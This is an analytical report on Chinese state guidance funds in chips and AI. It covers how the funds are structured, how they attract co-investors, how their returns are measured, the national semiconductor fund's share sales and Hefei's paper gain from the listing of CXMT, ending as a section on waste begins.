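# The track record of state guidance funds in semiconductors and AI

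## How state guidance funds work

A state guidance fund is an investment fund that a government sets up to buy stakes in companies in industries it considers strategic. It combines public money with money from other investors. China has by far the largest system. At the end of 2024 it had 2,178 government guidance funds, to which the state and its co-investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion), according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Nearly a quarter of the capital that such funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. Israel, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have smaller state venture vehicles, a broader category that includes any government-owned or government-funded body that buys equity in technology companies.

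Before China adopted guidance funds, its governments invested more directly. From the 1980s they used public money to found state-owned venture capital companies, which chose and held investments themselves. 程 and 郭 (2019), in *创业投资政府引导基金*, a review of research on such funds abroad, describe guidance funds as a response to both private investors' neglect of young firms and officials' poor investing on their own. In 2005 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, named the new instrument. The state would supply some of the money and choose the industries, and professional investors would find the companies.

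### From a ministry to a company

Most guidance funds use the same legal form as private venture capital funds. Investors called limited partners supply the money and can lose no more than they put in. A general partner manages the fund and picks its investments in return for a fee and usually a share of the profit. The state is normally a limited partner. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), which surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that the general partner may be a body created by a government agency for the purpose, a state-owned investment company or an independent firm.

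The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched the national venture capital guidance fund in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan of central government money. The money passes through one of the longer chains, which starts when the ministry pays into the company that runs the fund. Decisions at this level are political. China's cabinet must approve any national fund under the guidelines for government investment funds that the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued, and the ministries behind this fund chose which industries and what kind of company the money is for. The fund company's chairman, Huo Fupeng, also directs a centre at the NDRC.

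The company passes the money to one of three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the southern cities around Hong Kong. Local governments, state-owned firms and financial institutions also invest in these funds. The managers are CICC Capital, SDIC Unity Capital and Shenzhen Capital Group, all state-controlled (China Daily, *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light*, 2025). The size of the regional funds is unclear. China Daily reported more than 50 billion yuan each. Two days earlier, Ouyang's *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025) had reported more than 50 billion for the three together, and Wang puts their registered capital at 30 to 47 billion each.

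The regional manager then chooses sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run. According to Ouyang, the regional fund is not allowed to be the largest investor in any of them, and each sub-fund must put at least 70 percent of its money into seed-stage and early-stage companies. The sub-fund's manager picks a company and buys shares in it. The sponsors plan more than 600 sub-funds and hope the 100 billion yuan will attract a trillion from local governments and private investors, so that the ministry's yuan would reach the company alongside about ten others. A fund that invests through other funds is called a fund of funds. The cabinet's guidelines discourage further layers by requiring sub-funds, in principle, to invest directly in companies.

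Officials are supposed to choose industries and leave the choice of companies to professionals. Under the Ministry of Finance's 2015 interim rules, *政府投资基金暂行管理办法*, finance departments should generally stay out of a fund's daily management. In practice, some funds give officials a role in investment decisions. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) cites a survey by Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks venture capital, in which 31 percent of funds had finance or state-asset officials as observers, 25 percent had them on the investment committee and 29 percent needed their approval for the final decision. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors, describes state limited partners who veto deals or select companies themselves.

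Losses pass back up the same chain. Suppose a regional fund provides 30 percent of a one-billion-yuan sub-fund, which then loses 100 million yuan on a company that fails. The regional fund bears 30 million of the loss, which its own investors share in proportion to their stakes. The treasury ultimately bears the national fund's portion. The sub-fund's other limited partners, perhaps a city government's fund, a state bank and a private insurer, bear the remaining 70 million. The sub-fund's manager loses its potential profit share and some reputation, but usually little of its own money. The company's founder does not have to repay the investors unless the contract requires the founder to buy back their shares.

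### Social capital and the price of attracting it

Chinese officials use the term "social capital" for money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned firms and state banks, which supply much of it. Luong and colleagues found that most guidance funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their money from social capital. Wei and colleagues report that private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised by 235 funds that the National Audit Office examined in 16 provinces in 2016. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to the wider Chinese private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021.

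To attract co-investors, the state often gives up part of its ordinary return by absorbing losses first or capping its own gains. Suppose a fund has 20 million yuan from the government and 80 million from other investors. If it loses 15 million and everyone shares the loss in proportion to their stake, the government loses 3 million and the others lose 12 million. If the government has agreed to absorb first losses, it loses all 15 million, and the others lose money only if losses exceed 20 million. If the fund instead gains 50 million, a proportional split gives the others 40 million, a return of 50 percent. If the government caps its own gain at 4 million, the others gain 46 million, a return of 57.5 percent.

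The 2015 rules allow the government to give up some of its gains, but they require investors to bear losses jointly and bar the government from guaranteeing anyone's principal or a minimum return, except where the State Council decides otherwise. Yet Luong and colleagues found sponsors who took on other investors' losses. *Guiding Finance*, an American Affairs essay on what the United States might learn from the model, also describes agreements to buy out limited partners at a price fixed in advance, which is close to a loan. Regulators were still fighting the practice in June 2026, when the State Council ordered a crackdown on debt disguised as equity, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (王 2026), by an analyst at a Chinese credit-rating agency.

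The share of a sub-fund that the government will supply varies widely from place to place. The 2024 call for applications from Guangzhou's Panyu district, *番禺区战略性新兴产业创业投资引导基金2024年度申报指南*, limits the district's contribution to 20 percent of a sub-fund and bars it from being the largest investor. Xiamen's 2025 measures on industrial supply chains, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, raised the ceiling on the government's share to 70 percent for funds that back start-ups. A fund at that ceiling relies mainly on government money and does little to guide outside capital.

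### Committed, raised and invested

The figure of 7.7 trillion yuan is the total promised, not the amount paid in or invested. A fund's sponsor first announces a target size. Investors then sign up for particular amounts, which together make up the committed capital. The fund receives cash only as investors pay in instalments, when the manager calls for money. The manager then has to find companies worth investing in, which may take years. Writers on the subject use "raised" sometimes for what investors have promised and sometimes for what they have paid.

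The rules cause government payments to lag behind commitments. Under the 2015 rules, a finance department releases its share according to the annual budget and the progress of the fund's projects. Panyu district pays its share last, in proportion to what the other investors have already paid, and pays no more if they miss the agreed date. This keeps public money from sitting idle, but one hesitant private investor can hold up the government's contribution.

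The 7.7 trillion yuan includes vehicles for public-private infrastructure projects. Without them, Wang counts 2,023 funds with 6.44 trillion yuan committed, against a target of 10.39 trillion. This total may count some money more than once, because it adds up the registered capital of each fund and guidance funds also invest in other guidance funds. A senior adviser quoted in 杨 (2025), *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, put the amount under management at about 4.5 trillion yuan in June 2024. New commitments in any one year are far smaller. They were 229.9 billion yuan in 2024, up 44 percent on the year before, according to the chip-industry news site Laoyaoba. Comparisons with a yearly budget, such as American federal spending on research, should use these annual commitments.

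### Why cities turned from subsidies to equity

Chinese cities used to offer cash, cheap land and tax breaks to attract companies. They paid for roads and industrial parks through financing vehicles, which were companies they owned that borrowed from banks on their behalf. In August 2014 China's legislature revised the Budget Law. From January 2015, local governments could borrow only through bonds that provinces issued within limits set by Beijing, and they had to include all their revenue and spending in their budgets. In autumn 2014 the State Council also barred the vehicles from borrowing for local governments and ordered localities to cancel tax breaks and subsidies that Beijing had not approved. It relaxed the order on tax breaks and subsidies in 2015.

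An equity fund suited a city in this position because the city could put in a fifth or a third of the money, raise the rest from others and announce the total. The accounts also looked better, because the 2015 rules have finance departments record a fund contribution both as spending and as a government asset, which the city can sell later, whereas a subsidy leaves no asset. Equity is also harder for outsiders to identify as a subsidy. An American Affairs essay notes that a White House supply chain review accused China of designing its venture capital model to escape the World Trade Organization's oversight, though the essay doubts that Beijing planned around Western institutions to that degree.

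Luong and colleagues list the Budget Law's new restrictions on local spending among several reasons for the boom in funds between 2015 and 2018, together with Beijing's own promotion of the model, loose regulation and imitation among local officials. Income from land sales has since fallen with the property market, which has added to the pressure to use funds. *政府引导基金的抉与择*, by 魏, 陈 and colleagues (2024), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, describes a shift from "land finance" to "equity finance", in which cities hope to rebuild their tax base by holding stakes in growing firms. *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营* (周, 2025) reports that many of the old financing vehicles, which can now hardly take on new debt, have moved into industrial investment with guidance funds as a core asset. Beijing has started to restrict the funds. The 2025 guidelines forbid local governments to set up funds to lure companies to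 their area or to finance their contributions with irregular debt, and under the June 2026 order counties may in principle set up no new funds.

### The arguments for and against

The economic case for guidance funds starts from the idea that private investors spend too little on projects that would benefit society. 丛, 李 and 谷 (2019), in *国有创投资本对民营资本的引导效应研究*, attribute this gap to poor information and spillovers. A founder knows far more about an untested technology than any outside investor, so outsiders demand a high return for the risk or don't invest. Much of the benefit also goes to people who didn't pay for it. When a maker of chip equipment solves a hard problem, its customers get better machines and its rivals hire away the engineers who solved it, but the investor collects only the firm's profit.

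Projects that take a long time to develop suffer most. The manager of one leading guidance fund told an interviewer that a science start-up needs at least five or six years before anyone can judge it, Luong and colleagues report. Many firms run out of money between a working prototype and mass production, a stage that investors call the valley of death. Shengrui, a company in the city of Weifang, had developed an eight-speed automatic gearbox but could not afford to produce it at scale. The city set up a fund for that one project, which supplied 13.2 million yuan of equity and 100 million yuan of debt for a production line. City officials present this as a success for the guidance fund model, but it is at least as much a success for lending, because most of the money was debt.

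Supporters also argue that funds choose projects better than grant programs do, because co-investors with their own money at stake will check a project more carefully than an official who hands out subsidies. Concessions that protect co-investors from the first loss weaken this argument, since they give those investors less reason to look closely. The argument is weaker still where the co-investor is a state bank acting on instructions.

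Critics doubt that the state can choose good investments, even with hired managers. Officials cannot easily tell a promising chip designer from one that only sounds promising, so they hire fund managers to choose. But the best managers need government money least and are least willing to accept its conditions. An executive at a leading venture capital firm told Wei and colleagues that top firms can raise what they need from the market and find the government's contributions small. Local governments, meanwhile, may demand that private investors put in two or three times as much as the guidance fund, and that the money go to a particular place or industry. The managers who accept tend to be weaker and less able to raise the private money that the fund is supposed to attract.

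Politics further distorts investment choices. A local leader who moves on after a few years gains from announcing a big fund but seldom sees how it ends, which is one reason a fund's horizon can be shorter in practice than in its documents. Officials who stay may instead fear that any failed investment will look like squandered state assets.

Guidance funds also face a soft budget constraint, which makes them lenient in large decisions even though they are cautious in small ones. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for firms in socialist economies. It means the expectation that the state will rescue a failing project, which weakens the pressure to stop it or run it well. A private investor who loses faith in a chip plant stops funding it. But a city that owns a third of the plant, has promised jobs there and has lent to its suppliers may find another round of funding easier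 to explain than a closure, and the plant's managers and creditors know this.

Some defenders do not dispute the waste. American Affairs argues that the programmes that built China's high-speed railways and supported the telecoms firm Huawei also misallocated resources but still achieved the government's goal of growing the industry. Wang takes a similar view of AI, judging the funds a poor way to earn returns but so far an effective way to industrialise the technology. Defenders and critics disagree partly about how much money a national industry is worth and partly about whether the industry would have grown anyway.

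### Patience, lower returns and direction

Discussion of these funds tends to merge three properties of an investor that can each occur without the others.

Patient capital is money whose owner can wait many years for a return. A university endowment that locks its money into a venture fund for a decade is patient, but it may still insist on a higher return than the stock market pays. Concessionary capital is money whose owner accepts a lower expected return for the sake of another goal. American Affairs describes a similar test used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts a government's stake as "below-market equity" if the government tolerates lower returns than private investors would. A fund that earned 2 percent made a concession if it was aiming for 2 percent, but if it was aiming for 15 percent, it made bad investments or had bad luck. Accounts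 record only what the fund earned, so they are not enough on their own to tell which happened.

State direction means that a government decides what the money is for. The government doesn't have to commit the money for a long time or accept a lower return. Under the 2015 rules, it may leave a fund early, without the other investors' consent, if the fund has made no investment a year after the state's money arrived or has strayed from the policy goals. A ministry can also order a state-owned firm to invest in chips and still expect a full commercial return.

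Chinese leaders took up the phrase "patient capital" at a Politburo meeting in April 2024. As Wang explains it, their usage combines a long horizon, a high tolerance for risk and a readiness to absorb failed projects. An investor can have a long horizon without a high tolerance for risk, for example by waiting thirty years for a toll road that is almost certain to pay. The director of a large Beijing fund, whom Luong and colleagues quote, went further and included the purpose of the investment, saying that patient capital "is not only measured by time" and that its core function is to invest in scientific and technological innovation.

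Real funds mix the three in different amounts. The rules of the national fund for turning public research into products, *国家科技成果转化引导基金管理暂行办法*, commit it in a single sentence to a "non-profit" principle, which makes it openly concessionary, and to a market-based approach. The national semiconductor fund (the Big Fund) had to separate a strategic part, which sought no return, from a commercial part. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, regard direction as the distinctive feature of the Chinese system. In their account, the state puts technology ahead of profit and controls where the money goes, whereas European state venture funds have mostly reduced risk for private investors and left the choice of industry open.

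### Four tests, and what would have happened anyway

A state guidance fund can be judged on returns, waste, capability and risk appetite, and it may do well on some and badly on others. Returns are measured by whether the fund made a gain, counting both cash from sales and the estimated value of shares it still holds. Waste is money that sat idle, went to fraud or paid for plants that nobody needed. Failure alone is not waste, because a portfolio of risky firms should contain failures, so the 2025 guidelines tell assessors not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of one project or one year. Capability is what the funded companies can now make, measured against the best in the world. A fund shows risk appetite if it backed young and uncertain companies that private investors avoided, rather than safe ones.

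Under criteria that China's National Development and Reform Commission issued in 2018, half of a fund's overall score depends on policy performance, which includes how much other capital it attracted and whether that capital went to favoured industries. Financial results count only when the fund winds up, so a fund can score well for years regardless of what it earns.

Behind all four tests is the harder question of additionality, or what would not have happened without the investment. Suppose a chip designer raises 100 million yuan, 20 million of it from a guidance fund. If private investors would otherwise have supplied the full 100 million, the fund crowded out 20 million of private money and changed only who owns the shares. If they would have supplied only 50 million, the fund's 20 million brought in another 30 million of private money, which is crowding in. The company's accounts look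 the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell crowding in from crowding out.

Comparing funded firms with unfunded ones doesn't reliably show whether the funding helped, because fund managers do not choose at random. Whatever effect the money had, funded firms will look better if managers pick firms that were already doing well, and worse if political pressure steers managers to struggling local firms. The usual measure of success, how many yuan of other capital each budget yuan attracts, can also mislead because that capital may itself be state money. 魏 and colleagues estimate that two layers of funds multiply budget money about fourfold. If private investors supply only 15 percent of the total, as in the 2016 audit, then only about 0.6 of those four yuan are private and most of the rest is state money. This is only a rough estimate, since the two figures come from different samples.

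Good returns do not prove additionality (that a fund made investments private investors would not have made), and may even be evidence against it. If a stake was an obviously good investment, private investors would probably have bought it. A fund that fills a real gap should hold many stakes that looked unattractive at the time, which may lower its returns even when the country gains.

How much a guidance fund adds also depends on whether the gain is counted for the city or for the country. When a city uses its fund to draw a factory away from a neighbouring province, all the factory's jobs and taxes are new to the city, but China as a whole may gain none, despite the public money spent on the move.

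## What fund accounts, share sales and listings show about returns

Most of the gains that Chinese state investors could show in 2026 were estimated increases in the value of stakes they had not sold.

### How to measure a return

The simplest measure is the multiple, which adds the money a fund has paid back to the estimated value of what it still holds, then divides the total by the money its investors put in. If a fund buys ten stakes for 10 million yuan each, and nine return 5 million each while the tenth returns 300 million, the fund has turned 100 million into 345 million, a multiple of 3.45.

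The internal rate of return, unlike the multiple, accounts for time. It is the yearly growth rate that would turn the investors' payments into the money they got back, given the dates of both. If the fund above pays out everything after ten years, the rate r solves 100 × (1 + r)¹⁰ = 345, which gives about 13 percent a year. The same 345 million would mean 28 percent a year if paid out after five years, and less than 9 percent after fifteen. A manager who wants a high internal rate of return therefore has a reason to sell early, which conflicts with the fund's intended role as a patient investor.

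To check whether the investors could have done better elsewhere, which neither figure shows, analysts calculate what the same money would have earned in an index of listed shares if invested and withdrawn on the same dates. If the index grew 8 percent a year, 100 million would have become 216 million, and the fund returned 1.6 times as much. If it grew 15 percent, the 100 million would have become 405 million, and the investors would have been better off in the index even though the fund more than tripled their money.

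The fund's result in this example depends on the tenth company. Without it, the fund would have spent 90 million and recovered 45 million, losing half its money. Venture portfolios often depend on one company in this way, so neither the number of failures nor the best single result is a good guide to a portfolio's overall return.

The date of the assessment also matters, because failing companies usually run out of money before successful ones have grown. The table below follows the same ten stakes, assuming that the nine in weak companies fall to half their cost within four years and that the fund sells none of the ten.

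| Date of the assessment | Value of the ten stakes (million yuan) | Multiple | Return per year | Value relative to an index growing 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4, tenth company still valued at cost | 55 | 0.55 | −14% | 0.40 |
| Year 8, tenth company worth 80 million | 125 | 1.25 | 3% | 0.68 |
| Year 10, tenth company worth 300 million | 345 | 3.45 | 13% | 1.60 |
| Year 11, tenth company's share price has halved | 195 | 1.95 | 6% | 0.84 |

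The fund appears to have done very badly in year 4 and very well in year 10, but a year later it has fallen behind the index again. The return isn't final until the fund sells, so a manager who sells in year 10 keeps the 345 million, while one who has to keep holding for policy reasons may not.

### The early record

As of March 2018, the average return that Chinese state-led industrial funds made when they sold a stake was less than a third of the average for private equity funds. The comparison comes from a 2019 article by Gong and colleagues, which Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami quote in a column on the economics site VoxEU. Gong and colleagues blamed government involvement in running the funds and argued that the low returns made it harder to attract other investors.

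The date weakens the comparison because most of these funds started in the boom that began in 2015 and were only in about year 3 in the table's terms. If they had sold a stake by then, they had sold it before the company had time to become a large success. Private equity funds had been operating in China for longer and probably had more mature holdings to sell. Concessions may also explain part of the gap, since a state investor that agrees to cap its gain will report a lower return even on a well-chosen company.

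In the 2018 data that the same column cites, 42 percent of guidance fund investments went to companies that were already expanding and 31 percent to mature ones. Stakes like these should pay off sooner than stakes in start-ups, so the gap of more than two-thirds is probably a sign of weak selection or weak management in those years, though not a reliable measure of how weak.

### The Big Fund begins to sell

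The national semiconductor fund, whose first phase dates from 2014, has started selling its holdings. That phase raised 138.72 billion yuan, and a second raised 204.15 billion in 2019, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a digest of reporting by the business magazine Caixin. The main investors in the first phase included the Ministry of Finance, the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank and the state tobacco company. The ministry and the major state banks back the third phase, which began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The three phases total about 687 billion yuan.

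Phase I, which put most of its money into large manufacturers, is now selling. Phase II is both buying and selling. Phase III is investing more cautiously than the earlier phases, after a corruption scandal brought down several of the fund's executives.

In November 2025 phase I announced plans to sell up to 3 percent of Piotech, which makes chip production equipment, and up to 1.5 percent of the chipmaker Yandong Microelectronics. At the share prices of the time, the sales would raise about 2.6 billion yuan and 500 million yuan respectively (Wei, 2025, *China’s Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong*). Two earlier sales of Yandong shares that year raised at least another 500 million yuan. Phase I also sold shares in Naura, a larger equipment maker, for the third time, cutting its stake below 5 percent after nearly a decade. Excluding Naura, the planned and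 earlier sales total about 3.6 billion yuan, less than 3 percent of what phase I raised.

The fund sold more shares in early 2026, as its early phases entered what Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) described as their exit cycle. Most of the sales were small relative to the fund's stakes. It cut its stake in Suzhou Centec, which designs chips for network switches, from 14.6 to 14 percent, selling about 4 percent of its holding. It planned to sell up to a fifth of its stake in a Shanghai silicon wafer maker that it had helped to found. Not every sale was from a successful investment. The fund planned to sell up to 2 percentage points of its 5.73 percent stake in Anlogic, a chip designer that expected to lose 230 to 280 million yuan for 2025 on falling revenue.

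China Policy cites investors who attribute the sales to the age of the fund's early phases and to a plan to concentrate new money on materials, equipment and other technologies that China still has to import. The sale announcements disclose how many shares the fund means to sell, which is enough to estimate the proceeds but not the return. Calculating a multiple also requires knowing what the fund paid years earlier and what happened to its stakes in companies that never listed.

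The Big Fund received shares rather than cash in its largest transaction of 2026. In June, SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest contract chipmaker, bought the 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary that it did not already own. It paid the five outside shareholders, including the Big Fund, with 547 million new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan. The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (Cao, 2026).

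The deal valued each new share at about 74 yuan. SMIC's shares closed at 163.58 yuan on 13 July, according to a comparison of chipmakers in the July 2026 listing announcement of the memory maker CXMT. At that price the 547 million shares were worth about 89 billion yuan. The parties had proposed the deal the previous August and had probably fixed the price long before it closed. The Big Fund exchanged a stake it could not easily sell for shares in a listed company, so its gain is larger on paper and easier to turn into cash, but still unrealised. At the July price SMIC traded at 278 times its 2025 earnings, and a fund that sells chip shares in such a market will report good returns partly because chip shares have risen in general. A fair assessment of the Big Fund would compare its returns with those of an index of Chinese chip companies.

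### Hefei and its memory maker

The city of Hefei and its province, Anhui, made by far the largest gain. Hefei helped to found ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea dominated the business, and a new entrant needed enormous sums before it could sell anything. *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan* (Cao, 2026) reports that private investors judged the venture too risky. The city took 80 percent of the first phase of a memory plant. The whole project, including later phases, cost 150 billion yuan.

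In the "Hefei model", the city's own investment companies take a large stake in a manufacturer that settles there, hold it through the bad years and build up suppliers around it. Hefei had earlier backed the display maker BOE and later attracted the electric car maker NIO. The model differs from a guidance fund in the strict sense, in which an outside manager picks the companies. CXMT's main state shareholders are a company owned by Hefei, an investment partnership in which that company is a partner, Anhui's provincial investment group and phase II of the Big Fund. CXMT's success is therefore stronger evidence for state investment than for leaving the choice of companies to professionals.

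CXMT would have made any fund's accounts look bad for most of its history. It lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023, when DRAM prices fell to their lowest in at least eight years, and 7.1 billion in 2024. It earned 1.9 billion in 2025 but ended the year with accumulated losses of 36.7 billion. A private fund with the usual ten-year life would have been under pressure to sell or close the company during this period, but the city and its partners stayed invested.

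CXMT sold new shares at 8.66 yuan each, and they closed at 49 yuan on their first day of trading in Shanghai, 27 July 2026. That made it the most valuable company on China's mainland exchanges, worth more than 3.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The next day China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026) put Anhui's stake at 40 percent, worth about 1.3 trillion yuan. The headline figure is almost certainly in Singapore dollars, because the story comes from Singapore's *Straits Times* and its yuan and dollar figures imply a rate of 5.2 yuan to the dollar. Xinhua's report of the same day's trading implies 6.8 yuan to the US dollar, which makes the stake worth about 192 billion US dollars.

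The figure of 40 percent is also generous. The partnership is CXMT's largest shareholder, with 19.5 percent after the listing. CXMT's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its half-year report, shows that Hefei's company supplied 48.9 percent of the partnership's capital. The same company directly owns another 10.5 percent of CXMT, and the provincial group owns 7.1 percent. Adding these stakes to the full holdings of the partnership and two smaller Hefei partnerships gives 40.2 percent, which matches the headline. Counting only the company's share of the large partnership, and leaving out the two small ones, gives 27.2 percent, a stake worth about 890 billion yuan at the first day's closing price. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the other partners may also be state bodies.

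China Daily's *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'* (2026) puts Hefei's stake alone at 33 to 37 percent and its paper profit at more than a trillion yuan. This range fits the broad way of counting, which gives 36.7 percent before the new shares diluted existing holdings and 33.1 percent afterwards.

The exact amount CXMT's shareholders paid is not public, but the company's accounts allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2025, net assets belonging to shareholders were 56.8 billion yuan, after 36.7 billion of accumulated losses. Adding the losses back suggests that shareholders had contributed about 93 billion yuan, although some of that is the accounting value of shares granted to staff. The existing shares were worth about 5.6 times that amount at the offer price and almost 32 times at the first day's close. In June, seven weeks before that close, Cao reported estimates that valued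 the whole company at about 150 billion yuan, which would have been 1.6 times the contribution.

A full account for Hefei would also count the city's investment in one of CXMT's main plants as a cost and the city's share of that plant's profits as part of the return. CXMT owns only about 31 percent of the plant and controls it through agreements with other investors, one of them Hefei's industrial investment group.

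### How much of the gain is cash

Almost none of this gain has been turned into cash. CXMT sold only new shares in the listing, so the proceeds of up to 66.6 billion yuan went to the company and existing shareholders sold nothing. Hefei's main holding company, the large partnership, the provincial group and phase II of the Big Fund have all agreed not to sell for 36 months, until July 2029. CXMT proposed no dividend for the first half of 2026, and its ten largest shareholders had not pledged any of their shares as security for loans by the end of June.

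A fund's paper gains can come mostly from one company. Phase II of the Big Fund owns 5.26 billion CXMT shares, worth about 258 billion yuan at the close of CXMT's first day of trading, which is more than the 204 billion yuan phase II raised for all its investments.

CXMT's shares closed at 52.87 yuan on 30 July, which valued the company at 3.54 trillion yuan. Its value fell below 3 trillion yuan on 15 October as chip shares dropped around the world, then recovered to that level the next day, according to 곽's *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (2026). On the morning of 19 October the shares were down another 6.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Forecasts Up to 132.5 Billion Yuan in Nine-Month Profit* (2026). They were then about 15 percent below the first day's close but still at nearly five times the offer price.

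Only about 6 percent of CXMT's shares can be traded, and their price sets the value of all the rest. In October the chairman proposed that the company buy back up to 2 billion yuan of its shares, enough for about 1 percent of the tradable shares but less than 0.1 percent of the company. If Hefei tried to sell a third of CXMT, it would not get the current market price.

Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors that went public in December 2025, is an example of what may happen when restrictions on share sales end. On 7 September 2026 the first batch of its restricted shares became tradable, and the price fell 20 percent, the most that the exchange allows in a day, according to Yicai's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026). It closed at 415 yuan, down from about 600 on its first day of trading but still well above the offer price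 of 114. Roughly a third of CXMT's shares will become tradable in July 2027, when the 12-month restrictions on most of the smaller investors end. The main state shareholders must wait two years longer and will bear the risk of a fall in the meantime.

### A shortage or a good choice

CXMT's profits come from the most extreme memory market in decades. It earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after losing 2.3 billion a year earlier. It expected to earn 131 to 132.5 billion in the first nine months (Li 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). AI data centres need large amounts of DRAM, and the world's manufacturers have been unable to supply enough since the second half of 2025.

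Every large producer gained. The American firm Micron made 28.2 billion US dollars in the three months to late May 2026, about 15 times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *Micron's Strong Results Send Chinese Memory Chip Stocks to Record Highs* (2026).

Market data can separate the effect of the shortage from CXMT's own progress. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the volume sold rose by only about 4 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Nearly all of that growth therefore came from higher prices. CXMT's revenue rose by 613 percent to 118.7 billion yuan, 7.1 times the previous year's level. Growth at the market's rate would have brought it to 4.7 times that level. The company's own growth accounts for the remaining factor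 of about 1.5, which is broadly consistent with the rise in its share of world DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 percent.

The effect on profit is even larger. After manufacturing costs, CXMT kept 89.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan. If CXMT's prices rose over the year by as much as the market average, the same chips would have brought in about 26 billion yuan at the previous year's prices, leaving a gross profit of about 14 billion. This estimate is crude because CXMT sells a different mix of chips from its rivals, but it suggests that the shortage produced most of the profit and that the company would still have covered its manufacturing costs without the shortage.

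At a November briefing, CXMT's president attributed the growth to higher prices, more capacity and a faster build-up of production, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). In its listing announcement, the company warned investors that large price increases could not last and that profits might fall sharply or turn into losses once rivals' new factories opened. It has since signed long-term supply contracts with several large customers, which should soften any fall in profits.

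Investors are counting on much of the boom continuing. A market value of 3 trillion yuan equals about 17 years of CXMT's profits at the pace of the first nine months of 2026, but 1,600 years at the 2025 level.

The size of Hefei's gain is largely luck, because nobody in 2016 could have planned for an AI memory shortage nine years later. Its decision to enter the industry and stay in it deserves more credit. DRAM prices rise and fall violently, and a producer that survives the bad years can expect to earn a great deal in some later year. A new producer also loses money for years before it can make good chips in volume. Hefei could profit from the shortage because it had funded those years when private investors would not. That supports the case for patient state money, though a gain of a trillion yuan overstates it.

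### One company among thousands of stakes

The gain on CXMT is large relative to the capital of all China's guidance funds. Wang counted 2,023 guidance funds, excluding infrastructure vehicles, with 6.44 trillion yuan of committed capital. A fifth of that is about 1.3 trillion yuan, the same as the reported value of Anhui's holding in CXMT. One success on this scale could therefore cover the losses of a very wasteful system that lost a fifth of its capital, if the shares could be sold at today's price.

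A second large gain may follow. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a flash memory maker in Wuhan that the Big Fund's first phase backed, completed a preliminary stage of the listing process in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). YMTC ranked third in the world by shipments in the second quarter, with 14 percent of the market. Its listing would not be independent evidence of skill in choosing companies, because it too would come during a memory boom.

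Listings also give a distorted sample. When a company goes public, it publishes its accounts and shareholders, and newspapers work out how much the state has made. There is no such figure for companies that close or struggle on with a city as their main owner. The low average from 2018 is consistent with the enormous gain of 2026, since the example of the ten stakes would lead us to expect a few huge successes and many poor results.

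In a single venture fund, gains on the tenth company cover losses on the other nine because the same investors own all ten. But China's stakes belong to hundreds of different treasuries. Hefei, Anhui and the national fund own most of the state's share of CXMT, and investment bodies from Chongqing, Guangzhou and Ningbo hold smaller shares. A city that put its money into a failed chip plant elsewhere has no claim on any of these holdings.

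## What audits, prosecutions and abandoned projects show about waste

Evidence on failed funds and projects comes from commercial databases, government auditors, courts and the business press. These sources record several kinds of loss, which writers on guidance funds tend to group together as waste.

Suppose a city announces a 10 billion yuan fund but raises only 4 billion. One billion sits in a bank account for years, the manager steals 100 million, and the fund invests the remaining 2.9 billion in thirty companies, twenty of which fail and lose 1.5 billion. The idle billion and the stolen 100 million are losses however well the other ten companies do. But the 1.5 billion is an ordinary cost of investing in young companies, and the other 6 billion was never raised, so a critic who added all four sums and reported that the city wasted 8.6 billion would be overstating the waste.

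The missing 6 billion still counts against the fund, because the city promised money it couldn't deliver and companies may have planned around it. The failed investments count against the fund only if the whole portfolio does badly, or if the manager had good reason to expect them to fail when making them.

### Money announced but never raised

In early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of their 11 trillion yuan target, according to Luong and colleagues. Wei and colleagues found that of 1,849 funds in 2021, only 480 had reached their target and more than 61 percent were still raising money.

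| Date | Source | Funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
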